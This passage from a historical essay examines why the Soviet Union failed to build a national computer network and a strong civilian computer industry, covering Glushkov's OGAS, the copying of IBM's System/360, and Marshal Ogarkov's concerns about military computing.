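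In January 1970 the Soviet Union had only about 5,500 computers. The lowest tier of Glushkov's project alone would have needed nearly four times as many, even with one machine in each centre. He put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised that savings in the economy would repay it about five times over, though nobody had the means to check the predicted savings. He also warned Kosygin that the project would be harder to organise than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it would affect every branch of the economy and every office that managed one.

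When Glushkov submitted the draft plan for OGAS in 1964, Vladimir Starovskii, who headed the Central Statistical Administration, attacked it as too complicated and too expensive. Both complaints were fair, but OGAS would also have bypassed his office in collecting the figures that planners relied on. The government nevertheless gave the draft to the statisticians to rework, and then to the State Planning Committee. Glushkov kept writing to Party and government bodies, sending them nearly eighty memoranda on computing policy between 1968 and 1980, an average of one every two months.

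Glushkov was used to having to persuade officials. In his memoirs, which Malinovsky prints, he jokes that his "organizational efficiency coefficient" had never gone above 4%, since he had to talk to 25 officials before the government would consider a problem. He was describing his earlier work on computers for controlling factory processes, where officials had far less at stake.

### The Politburo meeting of 1970

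On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the small group that ran the Party and the country. Almost a year earlier, American researchers had made the first connection on the ARPANET, the computer network of the US Defense Department's research agency. The American lead had strengthened interest in OGAS, so Glushkov had reason to expect support, but Brezhnev and Kosygin, the two most powerful men in the country, were away.

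Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, spoke against the plan. He suggested simpler uses for computers, and mentioned a poultry farm where they controlled the lights and music to make the hens lay more eggs. He also had an institutional reason to object, because whoever ran OGAS would see how every ministry spent its money, and the network might well have ended up under his rivals, the statisticians. The Politburo put off the unified network and refused Glushkov the state committee he had wanted to run it. The reduced version in the next five-year plan left the ministries free to build management systems for their own branches.

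Mockery did not help OGAS. Kitov and Kitova say that hostile publications ridiculed Glushkov as a man who wanted to replace the Politburo with a computer. A *Times Higher Education* review of the historian Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* suggests that the ARPANET "appears to have signed the death warrant" for OGAS. The dates do not fit this well, because the Politburo took up the project after the ARPANET had started working, and Glushkov kept promoting it until he died in 1982.

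### What the ministries built instead

The Soviet Union had plenty of computer systems in the 1970s. Its first management system for a mass-production factory had been running since 1967 at a television plant in Lviv. Glushkov's institute then developed a standard version at a radio plant in Kuntsevo. Glushkov offered it as a model for enterprises under the nine defence-industry ministries, which set up a joint committee with him as its scientific head. One of the nine, the Ministry of Radio Industry, hired Kitov as chief designer of its own management system, which the government adopted as the model for all nine.

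The man whom the generals had dismissed for wanting to mix military and civilian computing spent the 1960s computerising the management of the defence industry. Civilian expertise could move into the defence sector fairly easily, and the defence ministries could use techniques from a television factory, but the planners never got to use the army's computing centres.

Most ministries outside the defence industry built their computer systems separately. Each chose its own machines, product codes and reporting forms, so one ministry's computers could not read another's files. Compatible machines from the ES EVM programme began to arrive in the 1970s, but they could not solve this problem on their own because ministries could still record the same goods differently. One might list steel by weight and another by type of product. A closed system also benefited the ministry that ran it, which could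 see more clearly what its factories were doing while the planners above it still saw only what it chose to report.

Factories also lacked interest in computing. Kitov and Kitova point out that planners judged them mainly by gross output, so managers gained little by using a computer to cut costs or improve quality. A national network would have carried their figures faster without making them more truthful. This weakens the assumption behind both Kitov's and Glushkov's plans, that a shortage of processed information held the economy back.

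### The army or the ministries?

*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) gives the best-known explanation for all these failures. Peters argues that the Americans built the ARPANET through well-managed state subsidies and collaboration among researchers, while self-interested Soviet institutions competed without effective regulation. In his words, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." An earlier draft, *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009), made the claim more cautiously, attributing the failure "in part" to infighting over resources.

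The obvious alternative to Peters's account is that the military refused to share its centres. This explains why the Red Book failed in 1959 and why the economists got nowhere with the Ministry of Defence a few years later. It cannot explain why the leadership dropped the network Kitov proposed in his first letter, or what happened to OGAS. Glushkov was not asking for the army's centres, and his opponents, the statistical office and the finance ministry, did not need secrecy to stop him. The clearest support for Peters is that the ministries themselves built incompatible systems after 1970.

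The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Peters counts the armed forces among the competing institutions, and *The information infrastructures of state socialism*, an online essay on his book, lists the military, the corporation and the state as parties to the conflict. The reply Fedorenko remembered fits this account, because the officials were defending a budget. On this reading, the military's refusal was one more case of an agency guarding its resources, but the military had more power than the other agencies. Starovskii, who disliked OGAS, had to argue against it, and the project survived for years in committees. The Ministry of Defence could end a discussion by pointing to the difference between military and civilian tasks, and it could dismiss an officer who persisted.

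If Rokossovsky's commission had agreed to share the military centres, economists might have had access to serious computing power in the early 1960s, when the institute set up to plan the economy by computer had no machine. They could have tested their models on real data and trained programmers. But sharing the centres would have done much less to improve cooperation, because the network would still have needed figures from the ministries, and the statistical office would still have objected to anyone else collecting them.

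Gerovitch also rejects the explanation that the network was technically beyond the Soviet Union, because Soviet engineers had overcome greater technical obstacles in the nuclear and space programmes. This is convincing as far as the engineering goes. But those programmes could take the people and materials they needed from other agencies, whereas OGAS required the agencies to reveal information about themselves and change how they worked.

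### How the ARPANET became open

The ARPANET began with military money too. In 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to fund computer research generously at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the programme, saw the computer as a means of communication as well as a calculator. Each group he funded built its own time-sharing system, which let many people use a computer at once, but the systems were incompatible with one another.

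Up to this point the American groups looked much like the Soviet ministries. In 1963 Licklider wrote to them urging common standards, so that different centres could be "netted together", and his successors built the network. Some of the researchers did not want strangers using their machines, but ARPA had paid for the machines and could insist on sharing. The first connection, from the University of California in Los Angeles to Stanford, was made on 29 October 1969 with money from both the military and the universities, according to Gizmodo.

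ARPA could build the ARPANET without persuading the American armed forces to open their operational centres. The forces ran separate, closed networks, including one for air defence that was already working in the late 1950s. The ARPANET connected research groups whose work was mostly unclassified, and its original purpose was only to let them share computers. Gerovitch thinks this modest aim may be why it succeeded where a plan to reform the whole Soviet economy failed. Kitov's proposal therefore compares worst with the ARPANET, because it would have put economists on the army's own machines. A closer Soviet equivalent would have been a network paid for by the Ministry of Defence and used by open institutes, but the officials who turned Fedorenko away thought that they would lose even their own funding under such an arrangement.

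The US Defense Department kept its operational users and researchers on the same network until 1983, when it moved the operational users to MILNET and left the ARPANET to researchers. By then universities had been using the ARPANET for fourteen years, and they had the software, the trained people and the habit of connecting their computers. The National Science Foundation built a larger network for them in the mid-1980s, the Defense Department shut down the ARPANET in 1990, and commercial traffic took over in the following years.

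## Separate military and civilian computer industries, and the decision to copy IBM

ARPA could require the computers it paid for to follow common rules, but nobody in the Soviet Union had imposed such rules on the computers its factories produced. In the late 1960s, 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their accessories and more than 30 plants were making them, without common standards for equipment or programs, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who wrote the review, was chief designer of the ES EVM from 1977 to 1990. Missile defence had its own line of machines, which few people outside the defence sector knew about.

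### Military and general-purpose machines

The missile-defence M-40 was twice as fast as the general-purpose M-20, but Lebedev's institute had designed the two for different work. According to Malinovsky, the M-40 could take in data from six unsynchronised sources, as a missile-defence computer must. Its successor, the M-50, added floating-point arithmetic, in which the machine keeps track of the decimal point's position. The M-20 apparently had this from the start, so an M-40 would have been a poor substitute for it in a physics institute. Floating-point addition also takes more steps than plain addition, which may explain part of the difference in speed.

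At first, few civilians could use the M-20 either. The State commission that tested it in 1958 called it the fastest computer in the world, and the first machines went only to institutions working on the most critical projects. Other scientists had to use the BESM-2, a version of Lebedev's older BESM with newer parts, which went into production the same year. Both were general-purpose machines, so here the state separated users by the priority of their work rather than by designing different kinds of computer for them.

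The institute's next general-purpose machine was the BESM-6. Lebedev's team tested a prototype in 1965, and the factory delivered the first machines in 1967. It contained 60,000 transistors, reached about a million operations a second and stayed in production for more than 17 years. Soviet computing centres used it, as did the controllers of the joint Apollo-Soyuz space flight in 1975. It was also used for military work, including missile defence calculations.

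The institute went on building special computers for the missile-defence system. One of them had three processors and performed 1.5 to 2 million operations a second. Malinovsky calls it the first Soviet computer based on integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single chip. That work led to the Elbrus-1 and Elbrus-2 supercomputers, which the institute completed in the 1980s. By then most civilian users had machines that followed IBM's designs, and the standard one was the ES EVM, while Lebedev's former students were still developing new designs for the defence sector. The Elbrus machines and the ES EVM therefore differed far more than the M-40 and the M-20 had.

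Quoted speeds are a poor guide to the gap between the lines, because Soviet engineers measured speed in different ways. The fastest machine in the first ES series, the ES-1050 of 1973, performed 450,000 operations a second, less than half the figure usually given for the BESM-6. But Przhiyalkovsky notes that on the instruction mix used in Western tests, the BESM-6 was about level with a planned ES model of 500,000 operations a second. The ES-1050 was therefore nearly as fast as the BESM-6, which had already been in production for six years.

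### Lebedev's institute moves to the defence sector

The 1961 transfer left Lebedev's institute in the Academy of Sciences in name only. Malinovsky mentions the transfer in his account of 1967, but he also says Khrushchev ordered it. Khrushchev lost power in 1964, so 1961 is more likely. Malinovsky thinks the move badly weakened the institute's authority. Scientists in the Academy could follow their own ideas, whereas an industrial ministry told them what to do and seldom supported anything else.

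Malinovsky himself writes that military backing greatly improved the institute's finances and sped up its research on fast general-purpose computers. The institute produced the BESM-6 after the transfer, which makes it hard to believe that the ministry had stifled it.

The institute's attitude to ordinary computers was more of a problem. In 1966 the Ministry of the Radio Industry, which now ran most of the computer industry, wanted a family of compatible machines for computing centres and information processing, with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. It gave the project, called Ryad ("row"), to Lebedev's institute. The institute replied with a report of some fifty pages in which it was sceptical about the whole idea of compatible machines. The ministry concluded that the institute was not interested and gave the project to another Moscow design bureau. Vladimir Levin, who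 led the project there, tells much the same story in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He and Przhiyalkovsky both worked on the system that resulted, so they had reason to present the institute as unhelpful. Their account is still plausible, because the state had rewarded Lebedev's engineers for building the fastest machines possible for a few demanding customers, and they had little to gain from a modest machine for factory accounts.

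### Chips and military inspectors

The Soviet Union built its main microelectronics centre after a proposal by an American engineer, Alfred Sarant. He came from the same communist group as the spy Julius Rosenberg, fled the United States in 1950 and reached the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s under the name Philip Staros. His Leningrad design bureau worked under military management. When Khrushchev visited it on 4 May 1962 with the head of the navy and defence industry managers, Staros showed him a small control computer and equipment for simulating air combat, and proposed a national centre. Within about a month the Party and the government had ordered its construction at Zelenograd, near Moscow.

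A colleague of Staros recalled that the centre's planners had taken IBM, Texas Instruments and Raytheon as models. All the decisions about the centre were secret. The chips were meant for many branches of the economy, but from 1965 the industry came under the Ministry of the Electronic Industry, one of the nine defence-industry ministries. Military customers presumably took the best chips first. It is much harder to establish how many chips reached civilian factories, and how good they were. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989), a study for the American National Defense University, quotes Yury Nesterikhin, the director of an automation institute in Novosibirsk. He complained of poor quality control and said that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere.

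Staros's own bureau was able to use one design for both military and civilian purposes. In 1964 it developed the UM-2, a small computer for aircraft and spacecraft. The design became the basis of the Electronika K-200, which industry used widely in the 1970s to control production, and of a control system for small submarines. The bureau could do this because it had both military and civilian customers, and the same engineers worked for all of them. A civilian plant could hardly have done the same with a secret design from another bureau.

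The ES EVM did give the armed forces and civilian users compatible machines, but on the armed forces' terms. In January 1969 the chief designers from the participating countries agreed to give military inspectors from the Soviet Ministry of Defence final control over the development of the whole family. The Hungarians, the Czechoslovaks and the programme's branch in Minsk objected sharply. Przhiyalkovsky, who worked in Minsk at the time, grants that inspection made the equipment more reliable and kept the military and civilian models compatible. But he thinks the drawbacks were greater, because the machines were heavier, testing was more complex, development took longer, and the paperwork hindered work with foreign partners.

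The Ministry of Defence bought no more than 20% of the machines, so the other buyers were paying for requirements that they had not set and mostly did not need. This cost came from joining the military and civilian sectors, which, like separating them, can harm civilian users when the military partner writes the specifications.

### Why designs and programs stayed where they were

Secrecy obviously kept some designs from spreading. A newspaper first revealed Lebedev's part in missile defence in August 1990, sixteen years after his death.

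But designs often failed to spread even without such secrecy. Levin's bureau in Moscow developed a fast computer called the Vesna, and the ministry gave it to the plant in Minsk to produce. The Minsk engineers had a successful line of their own, and production suffered because the Vesna was, as Levin puts it, a "foreign matter" there. He recalls that the designers of each Soviet computer thought their own approach still had a future, so they didn't have much reason to give it up for a rival's.

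The resulting variety tied each program to the type of computer it was written for. The BESM-6 stored a character in six bits and the Minsk-32 in seven, so the two could not exchange data directly, and a program for one would not run on the other. The government's plan for 1970 called for the Ministry of the Radio Industry to make 800 computers of 13 types, an average of about 60 of each, which was too few to justify writing a large library of programs for any of them.

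In September 1969 Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, a mathematician who chaired the government's commission on computing, told officials that the stock of Soviet programs was about where the American stock had been in 1960. He said Soviet programmers wrote excellent software for the internal workings of computers, but there was almost no standard software for processing information in factories and offices. This is roughly what one would expect in a country where weapons designers had been the main users of computers.

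Civilian demand was also weak. In the late 1950s Malinovsky was designing the Dnepr, a computer to control industrial processes, and sent more than a hundred letters to institutes, universities and factories asking whether they would like to help define it. Four replied favourably. Levin remembers that in the mid-1960s hardly any organisation could name a concrete problem for which it urgently needed a computer. Planners judged factories mostly by gross output, which discouraged interest in computers. Keeping computers away from civilians also prevented interest from developing, because people who had never worked with a computer were in a poor position to say what they would do with one.

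### Choosing which computer to copy

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different speeds that could all run the same programs, so a customer could buy a larger model without rewriting them. In the Soviet Union, Bashir Rameev, the former deputy designer of the STRELA, had already planned his own compatible family at Penza, the Ural-11, -14 and -16. Malinovsky says that Rameev set out the plan a year and a half before IBM published anything similar. Przhiyalkovsky replies that the Ural models were only partly compatible and that the fastest performed only 100,000 operations a second. Malinovsky, who strongly supports Rameev, admits that the machines had few programs.

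In January 1967 a joint commission of the Academy and the State Committee on Science and Technology recommended the IBM design for Ryad, so that Soviet users could run existing IBM software. Przhiyalkovsky remembers almost complete agreement and no alternative proposals. Malinovsky names one opponent, Viktor Glushkov, who thought the Soviet Union should learn from foreign machines without copying one that was already several years old. In October Glushkov and Rameev wrote to the ministry that copying System/360 would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s. They wanted a new family of computers based on Soviet experience that also took account of developments abroad.

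On 30 December 1967 the Soviet government issued a secret decree on the computer industry. The full text became available to researchers only in 2025. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) found that the decree planned a large expansion of Soviet production, supplemented by foreign licences and equipment. Ministries were to make 4,291 computers between 1968 and 1970, nearly all of them Soviet designs. The plan for 1968 to 1975 was 24,300 computers, 40 new plants and 56 reconstructed ones. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on Western export controls written before the full text was available, treated the decree as the point where the Soviet Union abandoned its own computer research and tied itself to Western technology.

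The two readings partly agree. The decree also provided for Ryad, and Bodrova and her colleagues accept that copying IBM gradually pushed out Soviet designs. They place the damage later, when the government failed to pay for its own plan. In June 1969 the head of the Party's defence-industry department, Ivan Serbin, reported that builders had completed 90,000 square metres of floor space in 1968 instead of 126,000, and that the government had cut funding to little more than a third of what it had promised. Serbin reported on computers for civilian use as well, although he was responsible for defence.

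In 1968 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project. East Germany was already copying a System/360 model. Malinovsky says that all the allies except East Germany opposed an exact copy. Przhiyalkovsky says that most accepted the IBM design and that only the Hungarians and the Czechoslovaks continued to want a different one. Both may be right if they are describing different meetings. According to a CIA report, work on some models must have begun before the apparent final decision in 1969.

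That year Rameev, by then deputy chief designer, reopened the question by proposing a switch to the British company ICL's System 4 or a similar machine from Siemens in West Germany. Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had launched Ryad, supported him. In December the minister, Valery Kalmykov, held a meeting to settle the matter, and Rameev took notes.

Sulim argued for working with the British company ICL, which would supply full documentation, train Soviet programmers and jointly develop the next generation of computers to compete with IBM. He said there would be no contact with IBM, that mastering its operating system, the program that manages the computer's work, would take 2,200 person-years, and that buying a comparable machine would cost 4 to 5 million dollars. Lebedev agreed, saying that the IBM design was old and did not suit very fast machines, and that Soviet programmers would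 learn more by developing a system with the British. Dorodnitsyn and the deputy chairman of the State Planning Committee also preferred ICL.

Przhiyalkovsky argued against switching because his side had already finished design documents for 7,000 units and would lose a year to a year and a half. Sergei Krutovskikh, the chief designer, said the Germans had gone too far to start again and the British cared only about competing with IBM. The mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura preferred IBM's software. Keldysh, now president of the Academy, wanted to work with ICL on the next generation instead. Kalmykov decided to keep the IBM design.

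Rameev was on the losing side and his notes are not a neutral record. His notes record nobody proposing a purely Soviet design, since the choice by then was between two foreign ones. They also record no mention of the armed forces' needs, although the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised defence production, had a representative at the meeting.

Levin, who was also there, thinks that Malinovsky makes far too much of this dispute. He says the ICL and Siemens machines were so similar to System/360 that the choice mattered little. He also argues that IBM was the more practical option, because translated manuals for its machines were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops, while the foreign currency for British or German licences did not arrive in time. The European companies later fell further behind IBM, which supports his side. But the ICL plan would have provided regular work with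 foreign engineers who wanted the project to succeed, which IBM could not offer.

In *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov blame the decision on ministries that looked after their own interests and on leaders who did not grasp how important computing was. They say the authorities ignored the alternatives that leading scientists proposed. This fits Glushkov's letter of 1967, but it fits the December meeting less well, because several of those scientists spoke there and the minister weighed their arguments before rejecting them. Sulim resigned as deputy minister and Rameev gave up his post. Lebedev, seriously ill, tried to warn Kosygin that copying would ruin the Soviet computer industry, but saw only a deputy.

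### What copying brought

The first machine, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971. By the end of 1973 the programme had produced six models and 99 types of accessory, along with operating systems with more than 4 million instructions. Buyers also got the main programming languages for science and business. No Soviet manufacturer had supplied so much software with a computer before.

The programme also gave the Soviet Union and its allies common standards for coding information and storing it on cards, tapes and disks. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* notes that earlier Soviet machines had often departed from standards used abroad. Factories in Minsk and Bulgaria could now make equipment for the same computer. Przhiyalkovsky cites a Soviet official's claim that the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers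 and 300,000 workers at 70 plants.

The main drawback was delay. In a 1991 study, Rameev listed the general-purpose computers in use in the Soviet Union on 1 January 1989 and matched each model with an IBM machine of about the same nominal speed. The table gives some of his results as Malinovsky reports them.

| Soviet model | First made | In use, 1989 | Comparable IBM machine | First made | Years behind |
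|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 3,396 | 360/50 | 1965 | 9 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 1,405 | 370/145 | 1971 | 4 |
| ES-1035 | 1977 | 1,872 | 370/138 | 1976 | 1 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 1,069 | 3031 | 1978 | 1 |
| ES-1061 | 1980 | 400 | 370/158 | 1973 | 7 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 933 | 370/148 | 1977 | 6 |
| ES-1066 and ES-1086 | 1984 | 43 | 3033 | 1980 | 4 |

The delay did not shrink steadily. The gaps of one year do not mean that the Soviet industry was a year behind IBM's best, because the 370/138 was one of IBM's smaller models. Comparing machines by speed alone also hides differences in reliability and memory, and Rameev's opposition to the whole programme may have biased his comparison. His count of the machines is harder to dispute. The most common Soviet computer in 1989, a quarter of the total, was comparable to an American model of 1965.

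Copying also left original design of large computers more or less to the defence sector, though the government had not intended this. Rameev's Ural line at Penza ended. The 1967 decree had planned a new centre for the ES EVM that would take in Lebedev's institute, but the institute stayed out and Lebedev refused to join the programme, saying "we are going to make something extraordinary". His colleagues went on to work on the Elbrus. Malinovsky thinks that engineers of the calibre of Lebedev and Rameev could have given the whole country better machines. He may be right about the hardware, but better software is less likely, because Soviet designers had not yet produced a large library for any of their computers and IBM already had one.

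Even with compatible machines, many civilian offices worked much as before. The American magazine Time reported that the Soviet State Bank, the largest banking operation in the world, had no modern computer system for processing cheques. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, bought two American computers in 1975, at about 5 million dollars each, to handle international bookings, but had not computerised domestic ones.

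### Counting the computers

The usual comparison for January 1970 is 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. The Soviet Union had about 242 million people and the United States 203 million, so there were about 23 computers per million people in the Soviet Union and 308 in the United States, or 13 times as many. The origin of these figures is unclear, but the Soviet one is at least plausible, since Malinovsky gives an output of 5,800 for 1966 to 1970 and the decree's target for 1968 to 1970 was 4,291.

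Malinovsky calls the 5,800 an annual figure and says annual output was to rise to 20,000 in 1971 to 1975. He must mean five-year totals, because the decree's 4,291 machines for 1968 to 1970 and his 20,000 for the next five years add up to 24,291, almost exactly the 24,300 the government planned for the whole period. Reading them as annual figures would overstate Soviet output fivefold.

Keldysh reported to the leadership that the United States produced 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, with 65 times the total power. If both ratios are right, the average American machine was about three times as powerful as the average Soviet one, so more factories alone would not have closed the gap.

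Rameev's list for 1989 comes to 13,613 general-purpose computers, a little over half the number the government had planned to build between 1968 and 1975 alone. The comparison is rough, because the plan seems to have included machines for controlling factory processes, and many early machines would have gone out of use by 1989.

By then the United States had more than 38 million computers of all kinds, most of them small. Wellman compares this with a Soviet plan to make "tens of thousands" a year and concludes that the two countries' production differed by a factor of a thousand. His ratio does not measure production, because it compares all the computers Americans already owned with one year of planned Soviet output. The gap was still very large, and personal computers had made it much wider.

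### The personal computer

The Agat was the Soviet counterpart to the American Apple computer. Leo Bores, an American eye surgeon who also ran a medical software company, visited Moscow in 1984 and heard a price of 17,000 dollars, about ten times that of an Apple. A 1986 report valued the Agat at 5,000 dollars, still several times the cost of comparable Western machines. Wellman says high costs and poor quality led the Soviet authorities to give up mass production. Bores's price was for a possible export sale, and Soviet prices in dollars meant little, so the quality problems are better evidence than the prices.

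The leadership had begun to take small computers seriously. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, said on television in March 1984 that the world was moving from making computers in the tens of thousands to making them in the millions, and that computer literacy was taking its place beside ordinary literacy. In September 1985 secondary schools began teaching a compulsory computing course. Most had no computers, so their pupils learned to write programs on paper. This was a reasonable way to start, but it could not give them the experience with computers that American teenagers were getting at home.

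In 1986 the government set up a State Committee on Computer Technology and Information Science to make the ministries follow a single policy. The 1967 decree had tried to do the same for large computers.

Personal computers also raised a problem that mainframes had not. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who used them, because a copier could reproduce banned writing. A personal computer with a printer could do the same in somebody's flat. Wellman begins his book with an openly fictional scientist, whom he presents as typical of Soviet practice. She has a computer at home but is not allowed a printer, and her laboratory keeps its printers under guard.

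Fear of uncontrolled copying gave officials a reason to be cautious about home computers, but it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. An Agat was too expensive for most families, and there were too few even for schools. Offices and factories were also short of computers, though the state could have supervised printers there as easily as it supervised copiers.

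## What the separation cost the Soviet armed forces

The Soviet armed forces had first claim on the country's computers from the start, but shortages in schools and factories may still have hurt them. Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces get the full benefit of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and spreads through the whole economy, only if civilian industry is good at it too.

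### Why armies need civilian industry

They call this process a general-purpose military transformation, and they expect it to be broad and slow and to work partly through factories. Their example is electricity. In the 1890s popular writers predicted electric rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and wireless. Even the dreadnought, the battleship that made older ones obsolete, owed much of its advantage to electrical range finders and communications, which let one position direct all its heavy guns.

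Electric motors also made mass production easier in factories, and in the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe also cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively.

American factories did not electrify in earnest until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technologies, since they too had to train people and change how they worked. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their own ships.

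Civilians have many more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so civilian firms came to set the standards and employ most of the skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about 40 dollars a month, while a civilian electrician of similar ability earned about 100. Until 1898 the American armed forces preferred direct current for every electrification project, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Separate power systems for military posts became expensive to maintain, and the army eventually switched to the civilian standard.

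### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe test their theory on Britain and Russia up to the end of the First World War. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry than Russia, which did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. British forces used wireless and electric fire control effectively in the war, and British signals intelligence could draw on the best electrical engineers of the day.

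Ding and Dafoe also looked at the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription to a tribunal in Middlesex. Among those who said they were more useful in their civilian jobs, electrical workers far outnumbered workers from the chemical, steel or submarine industries. This may partly reflect which industries Middlesex had, so it is weaker evidence than the output figures.

Russia's army and navy had sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Russian naval mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. The war cut off those imports, and Russian firms could not make the equipment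 themselves.

The Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners at Tannenberg, at the beginning of the war. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Russians also lacked people who could encrypt messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders.

Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to test whether general backwardness explains all of this. The submarine was new at the same time but had few uses outside war. The Russian navy had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer, the *Krab*. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. A submarine service needed a fairly small group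 of experienced engineers, which Russia had even though its civilian shipbuilding was weak.

The comparison supports the theory but doesn't settle much. The number of ships sunk depends on how many targets were available. Russian submarines also suffered from the country's weak electrical industry, because the navy had relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines. And a poor country might manage small projects better than large ones, whether or not the large ones involve a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe themselves present the case as a first step.

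The tsarist forces tried to build up a civilian electrical industry but had too little to work with, whereas the Soviet state kept its computers away from most civilians and so helped to create the weak civilian base its forces would later have to draw on. If the theory is right, the armed forces should have done well where a small team could build a few special machines, and badly where thousands of units each needed computers. The harm from the separation should also have been small in the 1950s, when few weapons contained a computer, and much larger by the 1980s.

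### What Ogarkov foresaw

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov became chief of the General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, in January 1977. Soviet military theorists counted two earlier revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, one from engines and aircraft and one from nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s their forecasters predicted a third, from microelectronics, lasers and other new technologies, which became known as the "military-technical revolution". They paid particular attention to machines that would help commanders make decisions. Russian writers later used the term only for advances in weapons that had not yet changed the strategy of war as a whole.

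*Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) reviews Ogarkov's publications from 1977 to 1985 and calls him the vanguard of the new thinking. Ogarkov's argument started from nuclear weapons. In 1983 he wrote that a defender would always keep enough of them to inflict "unacceptable damage" in return, so only someone suicidal could gamble on a nuclear first strike. If nuclear weapons were losing their military use, the outcome of a war would depend more on conventional ones.

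FitzGerald finds a further sign of this view in a change between Ogarkov's works. In 1978 and 1982 he wrote that new defences against nuclear missiles led to better missiles. His 1985 book left this out and described attack and defence as having reached some balance. She infers that he may have seen no military use in improving nuclear missiles further. A few missing sentences are weak evidence for this, but it fits his other writings.

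Conventional weapons were improving quickly. *The Fab visualizations*, a website with no named author, quotes an article for Victory Day in May 1984 in which Ogarkov said new conventional weapons would increase destructive power "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring it closer to that of weapons of mass destruction. He listed automated systems that find and destroy targets, long-range guided weapons, remotely piloted aircraft and new electronic control systems. All of these depend on computers, many small enough to fit inside a weapon.

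He had an American example in mind. The Pentagon research agency that had paid for the ARPANET was also running a demonstration programme called Assault Breaker. Its radar aircraft would detect armoured vehicles moving up far behind the front, and missiles launched from the ground or the air would scatter small guided bombs over them. Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on those vehicles, which were to form a second wave and exploit the gap after the leading units broke through NATO's defences.

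According to Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, the Soviets simulated Assault Breaker, an American system of sensors, computers and missiles, in a 1979 war game and found that their European strategy was useless if the system worked as advertised. It did not yet exist as a working whole, but Soviet planners took the result seriously and had their own name for this kind of system, the "reconnaissance-strike complex". The Americans demonstrated Assault Breaker publicly by 1982, and some components were in production by 1983.

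### Why the economy could not supply it

Ogarkov wrote that the main weapons systems now changed practically every 10 to 12 years. Leese says that by the early 1980s Soviet planners thought the cycle had become much shorter. Soviet industry could no longer supply enough of the computers, modern machine tools and microelectronics needed to keep up. Western technology was also harder to get, because export controls had tightened after the détente of the 1970s. The Soviet Union was already spending 10 to 15% of its national product on the armed forces, by the estimate Leese uses, and had little room to spend more.

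Ogarkov repeatedly asked for more money and for better practices in the defence industry. In September 1984 the leadership moved him to another post, which Leese attributes mainly to his demands for money to re-equip the conventional forces. His published statements make it unlikely that he believed in fighting nuclear wars, though many Western analysts at the time thought the Party had removed him for that reason.

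The leadership did not suppress Ogarkov's ideas. He repeated them in an article later in 1984 and in a book that the military publishing house released in April 1985. In January 1985 Makhmut Gareyev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, published a book that called much of the standard Soviet text on nuclear strategy obsolete. The Party seems to have objected less to Ogarkov's account of modern war than to paying for it.

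It is unclear how deep he thought the problem went. He asked for a larger budget, so he presumably believed that more money would help. The evidence that he thought money could not solve the problem comes almost entirely from one conversation.

### The remark to Leslie Gelb

Ogarkov was speaking to Leslie Gelb, a New York Times journalist and former American official. In the most quoted version, he told Gelb, "Modern military power is based upon technology, and technology is based upon computers." He said American children played with computers before they started school, while the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have them in every office. The Soviet Union could not make computers widely available, for reasons he said Gelb knew well. He said it would never catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and the question was whether it could have one without a political revolution.

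Leese opens his article with this passage and traces it to Gelb's column "Who Won the Cold War?", which the New York Times printed on 20 August 1992, about nine years after the conversation and eight months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Gelb told the story at least twice more, and the details changed.

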